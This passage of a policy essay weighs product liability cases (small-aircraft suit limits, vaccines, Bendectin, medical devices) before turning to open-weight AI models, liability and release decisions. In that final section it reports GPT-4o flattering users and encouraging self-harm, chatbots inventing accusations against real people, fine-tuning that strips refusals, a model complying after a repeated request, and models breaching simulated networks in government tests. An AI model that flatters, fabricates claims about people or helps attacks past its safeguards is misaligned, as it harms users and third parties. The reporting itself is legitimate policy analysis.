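where m is the share of the loss that the manufacturer will pay, H is the harm from an accident, r is how much the precaution lowers the chance of one, and c is its cost. Take an invented inspection that costs $300 and lowers the chance of a $500,000 accident by one in a thousand. It prevents $500 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. If the owner can recover 60% of any loss from the manufacturer, the inspection saves the owner only $200, and the owner skips it. Once the right to sue ends, it saves the full $500.

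This is hard to test because a change in liability law usually affects manufacturers and customers at the same time. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, saw that the 18-year limit separates the two effects. When a plane turns 18, its owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer, but the manufacturer designed the plane long before and can do little to change it. If other influences on safety change gradually with a plane's age, a sudden change in accidents at 18 should reflect what owners and pilots do.

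They drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from more than 210,000 and followed them from 1982 to 2003. In their main test, a difference-in-differences comparison, they checked whether accidents among aircraft over 18 years old fell after 1994 relative to younger ones, controlling for model, year of manufacture, calendar year and the ordinary effect of ageing. In a second test, they used only the years after the Act and examined aircraft as they turned 18.

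| Test | Change in the yearly chance of an accident | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft over 18, before and after the Act | −11% | Yes |
| Aircraft turning 18 after the Act | −12% | Yes |
| 19-year-old aircraft against 17-year-old | −15% | No |
| Pretending that the Act passed in 1987 | Slight rise | No |

An 11% fall takes accidents from about 7.4 to 6.6 a year for every 1,000 aircraft. Coincidence is less likely because the two main tests agree despite using different planes and years, and because the test with a false 1987 date shows no effect. The comparison of 17- and 19-year-old planes is the cleanest in principle, but it includes too few accidents to be precise.

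Helland and Tabarrok then looked for changes in behaviour. After the Act, the share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5% in models that had lost liability cover. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by an estimated 67%, but that figure is hard to believe, and the survey behind it covers only two years after the Act. The evidence on total hours flown was inconclusive.

The data on precautions came from accident reports, which underrepresent careful pilots, who have fewer accidents. Helland and Tabarrok therefore concentrated on accidents that investigators had blamed on weather alone. If weather affects careful and careless pilots equally, those reports should represent pilots more fairly. In this group, aircraft no longer covered by manufacturers' liability were 14.5% more likely to have had an inspection in the past year, and their crews were more likely to have worn seat belts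 and filed a flight plan. Overall, the share of recorded precautions that pilots took rose by about 10%. The sample is still not perfectly random, because cautious pilots stay on the ground when the forecast is poor.

The results weaken when Helland and Tabarrok separate accidents by severity. Minor accidents declined, but major ones, in which the plane was substantially damaged or destroyed, showed no significant change. Minor accidents were 12% of the total, so they would have had to almost disappear to produce an 11% fall in all accidents. Helland and Tabarrok consider this too large to be true and give it little weight.

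Helland and Tabarrok explain the pattern by noting that pilots already have a strong reason to avoid crashes that could kill them. But minor accidents are the least likely to lead to a lawsuit, so it is odd that losing the right to sue would affect them most. Owners with no claim to make may instead have reported fewer minor accidents. Helland and Tabarrok also estimate that the Act prevented about 58 deaths in a year, but this assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as others, which their own breakdown does not support.

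The study gives reasonable evidence that owners became somewhat more careful and flew less. It gives no sign that ending liability for old planes made flying more dangerous, at least in the first nine years. Once a plane has left the factory, its owner decides when a mechanic inspects it and whether to fly at night, so the owner bears some of the responsibility for preventing accidents. The manufacturer still knows more about the design and can warn owners about faults that appear late. The study does not show whether manufacturers became less willing to give those warnings.

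It also covers planes that companies designed when their liability had no federal time limit. Helland and Tabarrok suggest that this may have come close to the ideal result, because the manufacturer had designed the plane expecting to pay for accidents and the owner now maintained it expecting to bear the loss. A company designing a plane today knows that its liability will usually end after 18 years, so it has less reason to worry about metal that cracks in the 25th year.

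### What injured people lost

Pilots' associations lobbied hard for the Act, although their members would lose the right to sue. They evidently valued new planes more than that right. Passengers had no comparable say. A passenger cannot inspect the engine or choose the route, and gains little from cheaper aircraft. After a crash in an old plane, a passenger's family can still sue a careless pilot or mechanic, but the pilot or mechanic may have little money. If an old design defect caused the crash, neither may have been careless.

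The 1994 Act provided no compensation fund, unlike the childhood vaccine program, which took away most suits against manufacturers but gave families a fund in return. Robert Clifford, a trial lawyer, argued that year that the Act would move the cost of catastrophic injuries onto innocent victims and their families. He also argued that manufacturers had caused their own troubles by flooding the market. His first point is true of anyone whose valid claim the Act bars, and the Act bars valid and baseless claims alike because its limit depends on the plane's age. The shipment figures support his second point.

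In 2001 a Florida jury awarded $480 million to three people hurt when a Cessna 185 crashed in 1989, according to Flight International's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*. Their lawyers argued that the pilot had lost control because of a known defect in the seat latch. Cessna was considering an appeal. Such an award helps explain why insurers were afraid. But if the lawyers were right, the defect could injure people however well the owner maintained the plane. After 1994, the maker of a 19-year-old plane with the same original latch could usually end a lawsuit by proving when it had delivered the plane.

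The exception for deceiving the FAA is meant to cover the worst conduct, but it is difficult to use. Victims must state specific facts about what the manufacturer hid, and the evidence is usually in the manufacturer's files. In an early case over a carburettor float installed in 1966, a court refused to apply the exception because the allegations were not specific enough. In another, over the crash of a 21-year-old Mitsubishi aircraft, the court first ruled for the manufacturer, then agreed to reconsider after learning that the company had not been open about its documents. Stolzer, who describes both cases, wrote only four years after the Act, so later courts may have treated victims differently.

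## What the historical cases share and where they differ

The historical cases differ in how much harm the product did and in how well the evidence supports the claim that liability removed it.

| Product | True risk | Evidence that liability stopped or delayed sales | Main rival cause | Reform | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough vaccine (DTP) | Frequent brief reactions, lasting harm close to zero | Strong for the price rise, moderate for the exits | High fixed costs and price competition | Compensation program, 1986 | Lower pre-tax price, few new sellers |
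| Swine flu vaccine | About 0.5 to 1 case of paralysis per 100,000 people | Strong, but only for a delay | Bargaining with the government | Government takes over liability, 1976 | Makers release their doses |
| Lyme vaccine (LYMErix) | No excess arthritis found | Weak | Low demand after a scare | None | No human Lyme vaccine on sale since 2002 |
| Bendectin | Too small to detect reliably | Strong | Bad publicity | Judges screen expert evidence, 1993 | Same ingredients return in 2013 |
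| Copper IUDs | Small, mostly in the weeks after insertion | Moderate | Falling use and bad publicity | None passed | New seller in 1988, users return slowly |
| Implant materials | Severe in jaw implants, which the suppliers did not design | Strong | None of similar weight | Early dismissal of suppliers, 1998 | Implant patenting recovers, suppliers' return unclear |
| Small aircraft | Several hundred deaths a year, most after pilot error | Weak for the collapse, moderate for the years after 1983 | Recession and a glut of planes | 18-year limit on suits, 1994 | Output triples, then stalls |

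The Dalkon Shield is not in the table because A.H. Robins stopped American sales at the FDA's request, before the first trial.

### Conditions for a wasteful withdrawal

In the cases with the strongest evidence, the product usually earned little compared with the cost of a few lawsuits, as with Bendectin and the Teflon used in jaw implants. Ordinary defence costs seem to have mattered more than very large verdicts. The economist Kip Viscusi, writing for the Cato Institute, counts 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million by 2008, but the earliest was in 1985, two years after Bendectin left the market. Small aircraft fit the pattern of low earnings less well, because manufacturers could add some of the lawsuit costs to the price of a plane, which was about $100,000.

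The injuries were often common among people who had never used the product, as with seizures in infancy, birth defects, infertility and arthritis. The paralysis that followed the swine flu vaccine, however, is so rare that doctors noticed the extra cases within weeks. Patients with jaw implants also knew what had hurt them, and the dispute was over which company should pay. Most air crashes, by contrast, have a cause other than the aircraft. Viscusi reports that pilot error caused 85% of crashes, yet victims or their families sued after 90%. Other industry figures put the share that led to suits nearer a third, but even that would include many crashes that no manufacturer could have prevented.

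Several sellers, notably the makers of childhood vaccines and the suppliers of implant materials, also received very little of the value their products created. This was mostly not true of LYMErix and small aircraft. People do not catch Lyme disease from each other, so the vaccine protected only the person who paid for it, and most of a plane's benefit goes to its owner.

Taking more care would often have done little to reduce the seller's exposure. Merrell Dow could not have made Bendectin safer if it was not causing birth defects. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) points out that in a 1992 case over DTP, a federal court found that Lederle could not have designed a safer vaccine that the FDA would have approved at the time. Aircraft makers could improve new planes but not the thousands already flying. Copper IUDs are a partial exception, because ParaGard's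 consent form probably made claims harder to win.

Studying a risk can increase a company's liability. Viscusi describes a case in which jurors ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million in punitive damages over a minivan door latch. Chrysler had calculated that a new latch would cost 50 cents a vehicle plus $100,000 for retooling, and had decided the change was not worthwhile. A jury may fairly object when a company declines a 50-cent repair, but in one of Viscusi's experiments, mock jurors also punished a company that had used the government's own method to weigh the costs and benefits of a safety device. Companies that expect such punishment have a reason not to study the risks of their products.

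Insurers withdrew from many markets at about the same time. *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis* (Viscusi 1991) describes the main pattern of the early 1980s as "a disappearing insurance market". *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd 2007) cites figures showing that premiums for some commercial policies rose by 300% between 1984 and 1986. Products did not become more dangerous to a degree that would explain this rise. Searle and Cessna both stopped production in 1986, the year Lederle's vaccine price peaked, so the three cases are not independent. Insurance seems to have played little part in the withdrawal of LYMErix or implant materials, and Merrell Dow could still buy cover for Bendectin, though at a ruinous price.

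Thin revenue and lost insurance help predict whether a seller will leave, but they would drive out a dangerous product just as quickly. The other conditions help show whether the withdrawal is wasteful. If the injury is common even without the product and care does not reduce claims, expected liability can far exceed the harm the product causes. If most of the benefit goes to people other than the seller, society can lose a great deal when the seller gives up a small profit. LYMErix and small aircraft meet the fewest of these conditions, and the evidence that liability was the main cause of withdrawal is also weakest for them.

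### How typical the cases are

People remember these products because they disappeared or nearly did, so the cases can show that liability sometimes removes a useful product, but not how often. They leave out products that attracted many lawsuits and stayed on sale, such as the contraceptive pill. They also leave out products that companies never launched for fear of being sued, which seldom appear in public records. The cases could therefore make the problem look larger or smaller than it is.

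Critics of the tort system have collected many of the historical cases, and details can change in the retelling. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, writes that the small company that revived the copper IUD was "going without liability insurance". But according to a newspaper report from the time, the company's licence required it to show that it had adequate cover.

Some lists of businesses closed by liability include companies that deserved to fail. An encyclopedia entry by Viscusi names A.H. Robins and the asbestos industry among those that the rising burden of liability had shut down. Robins's Dalkon Shield was dangerous, and asbestos causes fatal lung disease and cancer, so liability did not over-deter in either case. If anything, it came too late, after both products had injured many thousands of people.

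### Effects on new products

Broader studies avoid some of this bias by looking at many companies, whether or not they withdrew anything. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product liability, research and development, and innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. Companies with higher liability costs relative to sales generally spent more on research. At the average level of liability, the estimated effect was a 15% increase in research spending relative to sales, but at very high levels the effect became negative. The link was stronger for research on new products than on production methods, as one would expect if companies feared claims over design.

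Bendectin and DTP would lie far along the declining part of that curve, because liability costs seem to have taken up most of the revenue from each. The comparison is loose, because Viscusi and Moore measured costs across whole companies, and a large company can absorb heavy losses on one product. But the comparison helps explain how liability can encourage research in general and still drive particular products off the market.

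Viscusi and Moore's study cannot establish that liability caused the extra research. It also found that industries with more patents and faster technological change had higher liability costs, so innovation may cause lawsuits rather than result from them. Evidence from changes in the law avoids part of this problem. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) reports Galasso and Luo's earlier finding that inventors filed 14% fewer medical device patents in states that limited the damages patients could win from doctors. The fall was concentrated in specialties such as surgery, where patients often sue. Doctors who fear lawsuits may be willing to pay more for safer equipment.

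Galasso and Luo later studied what happens when patients sue the device makers themselves. They followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020 and counted each company's FDA applications in each product category. They matched these with lawsuits that federal courts had grouped together because many patients made similar claims. The data include 37 such groups, which Galasso and Luo say involved 16 companies and 215,483 individual cases.

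While a group of lawsuits was active, typically for about seven years, the companies being sued were about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same category. Other companies in the category also applied less often, but the drop was smaller. Applications in other categories did not fall, even where the technology was similar, and patenting continued at the same rate. The rate of new products recovered soon after the litigation ended.

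Companies that attract lawsuits may differ in other ways from those that do not, so Galasso and Luo tested the result using two features of FDA regulation that reduced lawsuits. For 20 years the FDA kept injury reports for about 100 categories of device in a database hidden from the public, which made patients less likely to sue for reasons that had little to do with a company's research plans. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that most state-law claims could not proceed against devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, and lawsuits over those devices fell. Both tests supported the original finding.

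Some of the 40% fall may reflect useful caution rather than over-deterrence. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because claimants can use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Devices introduced during and after litigation were less often involved in reported deaths and injuries than earlier ones, and more of the companies' patents concerned safety. This suggests that lawsuits delayed new devices but also made them safer. However, leading companies with many products can wait out seven years of litigation, so the study is weaker evidence about companies that depend on one product or never enter the market.

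Immunity from liability can change companies' behaviour too. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) finds that after the *Riegel* ruling, approvals of devices in high-risk categories rose relative to those in low-risk ones. Whether patients gained depends on whether the extra devices were valuable treatments or ones that fear of lawsuits had rightly discouraged.

In their study of implant materials, Galasso and Luo found a much broader loss of innovation, probably because the lawsuits hit a supplier that could not design a safer implant.

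### Limits on lawsuits and accidental deaths

If liability keeps useful safety products off the market or makes them expensive, limiting it might save lives. Rubin and Shepherd tested this using accidental death rates, excluding road deaths, in American states from 1981 to 2000. They estimated how death rates changed when a state adopted any of eight legal reforms, after allowing for differences between states, nationwide changes over time, and factors such as income, age and alcohol consumption. Together, they associated the reforms with about 24,000 fewer deaths. Limits on product liability accounted for the largest share, and they estimated that death rates fell by 3.8% in the states that adopted these limits.

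That result depends heavily on how the model treats trends. If accidental deaths in a state were already falling faster than elsewhere when it passed a reform, the basic model would count the continuing decline as an effect of the reform. When Rubin and Shepherd allowed each state its own trend, the estimated effect of product liability reform changed from a fall of about 4% to a rise of 0.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also checked whether deaths had begun to fall in the two years before a reform and found little sign of it, but that check could miss a slow trend.

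Public Citizen's *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005) criticized an earlier draft, which had put the number of lives saved at 14,222. The group opposes limits on lawsuits, but some of its objections were sound. Many accidental deaths have nothing to do with a product, and poisonings rose from 9% to 28% of the total during the period.

*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) dealt with several of these problems by excluding drug overdoses as well as road deaths, allowing for state trends and extending the data to 2004. Caps on damages had little effect on deaths, but deaths fell by 2.8% after states limited joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of several responsible parties.

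Their explanation is that a rich defendant that has to pay only its own share will bring the other responsible parties into court, which gives those parties more reason to be careful. This resembles the finding that aircraft owners took more precautions after they lost the right to sue the manufacturer. Their data give little direct evidence about products, though, because falls were the most common cause of death and many lawsuits over falls are against property owners.

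A study of road deaths found the opposite overall. In *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2006) linked the reforms of 1980 to 2000 to about 7,500 additional deaths, but found fewer deaths after limits on product liability specifically. Together, these studies do not establish whether limiting product lawsuits makes people safer or less safe.

### Is product liability worth its cost?

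Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability is probably not worth its cost for widely sold products. A company whose product injures people will lose customers, and regulators may punish it. The safety benefit of liability is therefore only what it adds to the safety that markets and regulators would have achieved without it. Most Americans also have some insurance against medical costs, so lawsuits add less compensation than the awards suggest. Polinsky and Shavell weigh these benefits against the heavy legal expense of getting money to victims.

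Their evidence on safety comes mainly from small aircraft, cars and DTP:

- The fatal accident rate for small aircraft fell more slowly after strict liability arrived than it had in the previous 20 years.
- A study of car deaths from 1950 to 1988 by John Graham found no measurable benefit from liability.
- Suits over DTP multiplied in the 1980s, but the vaccine stayed the same.

Goldberg and Zipursky reply that a few inconclusive studies cannot justify abolishing a whole body of law, and that two earlier reviews of much the same research had reached no firm conclusion. They also call aircraft and vaccines unusual, because much of the engineering that keeps a plane from crashing is needed for it to fly at all, and because biology and regulation leave a vaccine maker few alternative designs. Makers of toys, power tools and household appliances may respond differently to lawsuits. Polinsky and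 Shavell accept that markets and regulators may work better in the industries they examined than in most others.

Both sides rely on Graham's work on cars. He examined five safety problems, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, which could catch fire in a crash. He judged that none of the improvements required liability, because concern for reputation or pressure from regulators would eventually have produced them. But he also found that liability contributed to most of them and brought some forward. Earlier improvements can save many lives. Goldberg and Zipursky cite Firestone tyres, which probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall.

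Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that markets and regulators would work as well without lawsuits. Litigation can uncover a company's documents, attract reporters and alert officials, as it did with the Dalkon Shield. Even if regulation and liability duplicate each other, that alone does not show which to cut. There is also an underlying disagreement about what liability is for. Goldberg and Zipursky believe that someone burned by a recklessly designed toaster has a right to hold the maker to account, whether or not the lawsuit makes later toasters safer. Better accident data would therefore not settle the dispute.

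Polinsky and Shavell are persuasive about cost. The makers of DTP, Bendectin and the Copper-7 all spent heavily on claims that were weak or baseless. Their inference about safety is weaker. DTP was already close to harmless in the long term, so we cannot tell from its history whether lawsuits make dangerous products safer. Aircraft safety may have improved more slowly only because manufacturers had already made the easy improvements. Galasso and Luo's later evidence on devices suggests that lawsuits can improve safety even in a closely regulated industry.

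### What each reform changed

Legislators and judges responded to the withdrawals in very different ways.

| Reform | Who pays | Time limit | Proof | Who faces the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu law, 1976 | The government, which could recover money from a negligent maker | Ordinary limit for claims against the government | No proof of fault for early paralysis cases | The government |
| Vaccine program, 1986 | A fund from a tax on doses | Three years to file | Causation presumed for listed injuries | The program first, then the maker on limited grounds |
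| Expert screening, 1993 | The seller | No change | Expert evidence that a judge finds reliable | The seller |
| Aircraft law, 1994 | The maker, then whoever else was at fault | 18 years from delivery | No change | After 18 years, mainly pilots, mechanics and makers of newer parts |
| Implant materials law, 1998 | The device maker | 90 days after judgment to bring a supplier back | Evidence of the supplier's own wrongdoing | The device maker first |
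| PREP Act, 2005 | A government fund | One year to apply | Direct causation of a serious injury | The fund, or a seller for wilful misconduct |

Changing who pays gave sellers the most complete relief, because it removed most claims before sellers had to hire a lawyer. It also moved the cost to taxpayers or buyers. The result for injured people depended partly on the standard of proof, which is much easier to meet in the childhood vaccine program than under the PREP Act.

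Expert screening can separate weak claims from strong ones when good research exists. The 18-year limit on aircraft claims needs no research and is easy to apply, but it bars older claims whether they are weak or strong.

Moving claims to another party makes sense when that party controls the danger and can pay. A device maker usually controls the danger, but Vitek was bankrupt and could not pay.

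None of these reforms worked mainly by capping damages. A cap would have done little for Merrell Dow or DuPont, because they seldom lost in court.

Most of the reforms also came years after the withdrawals. Cessna is the clearest example of a company that resumed making an abandoned product because of a reform. The 1976 law could succeed much more easily because the manufacturers had already made their vaccine.

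## Open-weight AI models: legal exposure and release decisions

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use those models over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights online, where anyone can download, run and modify them, usually for free. Like the chemical companies that supplied implant makers, the developer earns little from each use and does not control the finished product, but unlike them it makes most of the important design decisions.

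Two of the four questions from the historical cases can be answered briefly for open-weight models. The only reforms so far are proposals and some new laws aimed mostly at chatbots, so it is too early to judge their results. The other two questions, how large the true risk is and how liability affects releases, take longer to answer.

### Why a release is permanent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released four months later. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI has no way to retrieve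 the copies.

The developer of a hosted model trains it to refuse harmful requests, runs filters on questions and answers, and watches accounts for signs of misuse. Someone running a private copy can leave out the filters, and the developer cannot see what they do. They can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of the behaviour they want. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already altered thousands of open text models to stop them refusing.

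Users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Licence terms offer little extra protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

A developer can do more before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The model may then never learn it, which leaves less for fine-tuning to bring back. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons risks. One method added less than 1% to the cost of training, but it also threw out many harmless documents. Another team tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because people who defend networks need much of the same knowledge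 as people who attack them.

### Negligence and misuse by strangers

A person injured by someone's misuse of an open-weight model would most likely sue the model's developer for negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that releases a model without carefully checking how people might misuse it. A criminal then uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The paper suggests that the company could be liable under existing law if the criminal could not have done this without the model, or if reasonable safeguards would have prevented it.

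The company would reply that the criminal caused the damage. Courts now tend to accept that defence only if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime, and AI companies have spent years warning the public about misuse. In *AI's existential legal crisis*, the Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect company lawyers to press for less candour, because every warning is evidence that the company foresaw the danger. Chrysler's calculation about its door latch served as similar evidence before a jury.

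A judge can also decide that the defendant had no duty to prevent the misuse, however foreseeable it was. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that car dealers do not have to check whether a customer has a driving licence. Some courts have also found that gun makers had no duty to prevent misuse. But in 2008 Florida's highest court held that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. These examples suggest that a court would more readily find a duty for a model that can break into a company's network unaided than for one that helps people write letters. The outcome may depend on the state, as it has for guns.

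Some people in the AI industry think that the developer of a general-purpose model should never be liable for what others do with it. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible, but he also rejects strict liability for misuse. His example is a model that teaches programming well enough for a beginner to steal from a digital wallet. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it would have a strong reason not to offer the lessons, which are valuable to nearly everyone else who takes them. Under a negligence standard, a court can consider those benefits.

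### Proving that the model caused the harm

Causation may be a bigger obstacle than duty. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which model. A hosted service keeps records that can connect a user to an attack, but the developer of a downloaded model has no such records. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive, because the riskier way to release a model can be harder to sue over. Negligence law provides some incentive in the other direction, since a jury could decide that publishing the weights was itself careless.

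A claimant who identifies the model must still show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, the claimant has to show that the test would have led the developer to withhold the model or add better safeguards. The developer could answer that the attacker would have removed any safeguard or used another open model that was just as good.

That second answer is a claim about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. If a new model is no more capable than ones already online, an injury involving it would usually have happened without its release. The ordinary rule on causation therefore gives some protection to developers of models that add little danger, although they may have to pay for a long lawsuit to benefit from it.

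Courts sometimes relax the rule. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 federal appeal ruling that a jury may infer causation when an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens. He expects judges to be most lenient about causation where the evidence of carelessness is strong. This would put more pressure on reckless developers than on careful ones, but it also makes the chance of having to pay (w in the formula for expected liability) hard to estimate in advance.

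### Is a free download a product?

Product liability covers businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. In 2025, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Courts have disagreed about whether other kinds of software are products.

Releasing an open model for free may not exempt its developer from product liability. American product liability law also covers companies that give products away to promote another business, and a company might publish a model because it sells something that becomes more valuable when AI is cheap. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability arguably applies to such a release, but almost certainly does not apply if the developer had no commercial motive. A university laboratory might therefore face only negligence claims over a model that would expose a large company to product liability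 claims as well.

He also explains why courts might hesitate to go further. Everyone who distributes a defective product can be liable for it, so a rule that covered every free release could also apply to a hobbyist who builds the model into a free app. Courts have protected other component suppliers besides DuPont, reasoning in part that no insurer could price every possible use of a component. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a valve or a length of plastic fibre.

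### Defamation

Some of the first lawsuits over AI concern false statements about real people. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She did not decide whether Google was liable, because at that stage a Delaware court must accept the claimant's allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win.

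Because Starbuck is a public figure, he will have to prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He alleges in his complaint that he warned the company repeatedly before the statements appeared. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the developer after the evidence showed that ChatGPT displayed warnings about its accuracy and after the claimant failed to show that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the false statement. Adams distinguished that case mainly because it had reached the evidence stage and Starbuck's had not.

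Starbuck's suit covers Gemma, Google's family of open models, as well as the hosted services Bard and Gemini. The ruling groups them together as "Google AI" and does not discuss copies that other people download and run. A claim over such a copy would be harder to win. The developer would not have seen the statement or known who read it, and if the victim warned the developer, it could correct the next version but not the copies already in use. A claimant could still argue that the developer should have stopped distributing the model once it knew about the statement.

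No American court appears to have held the developer of an open-weight model liable for harm that someone else did with a downloaded copy. The best-known injury suits, such as *Garcia* and the suit by Adam Raine's family against OpenAI, concern chatbots that the defendant ran itself. Those companies could monitor conversations, change the model and suspend accounts, so a verdict against one of them would be of little help in predicting whether a court would hold liable a developer that could do none of these things.

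### Should openness earn an exemption?

Programmers have shared free software for decades with very little fear of being sued. Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that many people have wrongly assumed the same immunity covers open AI models. He traces the idea to charitable immunity, an old and now discredited legal doctrine that protected charities from suits by people they had injured. In his view, a developer still has to take reasonable care even if it gives its model away and the model does a great deal of good.

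*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under judge-made law, giving away spoiled food instead of selling it did not reduce liability. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) proposes the same standards for open and proprietary models, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research.

The contrary view is that responsibility should follow control. The founder of Drupal, a free system for building websites, argues for this in *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es. If someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website, the site's owner is to blame, because the owner controls what is on it. But the Drupal project is responsible for how quickly it prepares a fix and warns users when someone reports a security flaw, because it controls that response. Similarly, a model's developer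 would be responsible for training, testing and the decision to release, the company that builds a product from it would be responsible for what that product can access, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

Both positions make a developer responsible for a careless decision to release a model, but not for every crime that a user commits. They differ most over deliberate misuse that the developer could foresee. Choi's comparison with charity is a good argument that generosity does not excuse carelessness, but it applies less well to misuse, because spoiled food makes people ill without anyone misusing it. The argument from control also has a weakness. A developer gives up later control by choosing to publish the weights, so it would be odd if that choice also ended its responsibility for what it could have foreseen.

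### How dangerous are open models?

The best current evidence is about hacking and comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open models with closed ones. One test had 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The other was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert around 20 hours.

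| Open model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Result on the simulated network | Cost of one long attack run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | One released 4 months earlier | Matched a model released just under 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | One released 5 months earlier | Fell short of a model released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

AISI concluded that the best open model trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The closed models cost about $85 for the same long run. Safeguards barely slowed the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but complied when the testers asked again.

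In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack, and AISI then built harder tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into its most difficult simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger security than the earlier one, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team tried to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

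AISI tested the two models with their safeguards switched off, which anyone can do with an open model but the public cannot do with a hosted one. If the gap of 4 to 7 months persists, an open model that can do what the Astra models did will be online by about mid-2027, and an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would already have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that the earlier gap does not show whether open models will match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April.

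These results measure what models can do in a test, and nobody has a good count of the harm open models cause per download. That is a major difference from the historical cases, where researchers could eventually compare illness among users and non-users. But some harm is already clear. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

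Only some open models fit the label "low risk." Özcan and colleagues found that the largest of the ten most downloaded text models in mid-2025 was about 400 times the size of the smallest. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but a small model that sorts emails does not belong in the same category as a large one that can plan a cyberattack. A model can also move into a higher-risk category after release, when users find better ways to draw out its abilities, though its marginal risk may fall because stronger models soon become available.

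General statements about open models also go out of date quickly. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but it no longer is for hacking. As of July 2026, the founder of Drupal had seen no public evidence that an open model had made mass-casualty or similar harm much easier, though he thought one eventually would.

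### Three retreats from openness

Google's handling of Gemma comes closest to a withdrawal over liability. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her, with links to nonexistent news stories, and called this defamation. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website where developers can try out models. *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), from Blackburn's office, reports Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions and that the company had never intended the model for consumers.

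The timing suggests that the complaint prompted the removal, and Starbuck had sued Google less than two weeks earlier. But pressure from a senator is enough to explain the removal, even if Google never estimated damages. Google also kept Gemma available to developers through an API, which lets their software use the model. It stopped displaying Gemma's answers to the public itself, where a defamation claim would have been strongest. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) described this as a shift towards controlled access. If liability influenced the decision, it led Google to narrow how it offered the model.

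Meta had been the leading American advocate of open models. By August 2025 it had delayed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama models, and suggested that it might not publish its most advanced future systems. It cited "novel safety concerns". Commercial motives could explain the change just as well, because a company can charge for a closed model and Meta's Llama 4 models, released that spring, had disappointed. AI Frontiers argues that uncertain liability puts open developers at a disadvantage because they cannot control what happens after release, but it gives no evidence that this was Meta's reason.

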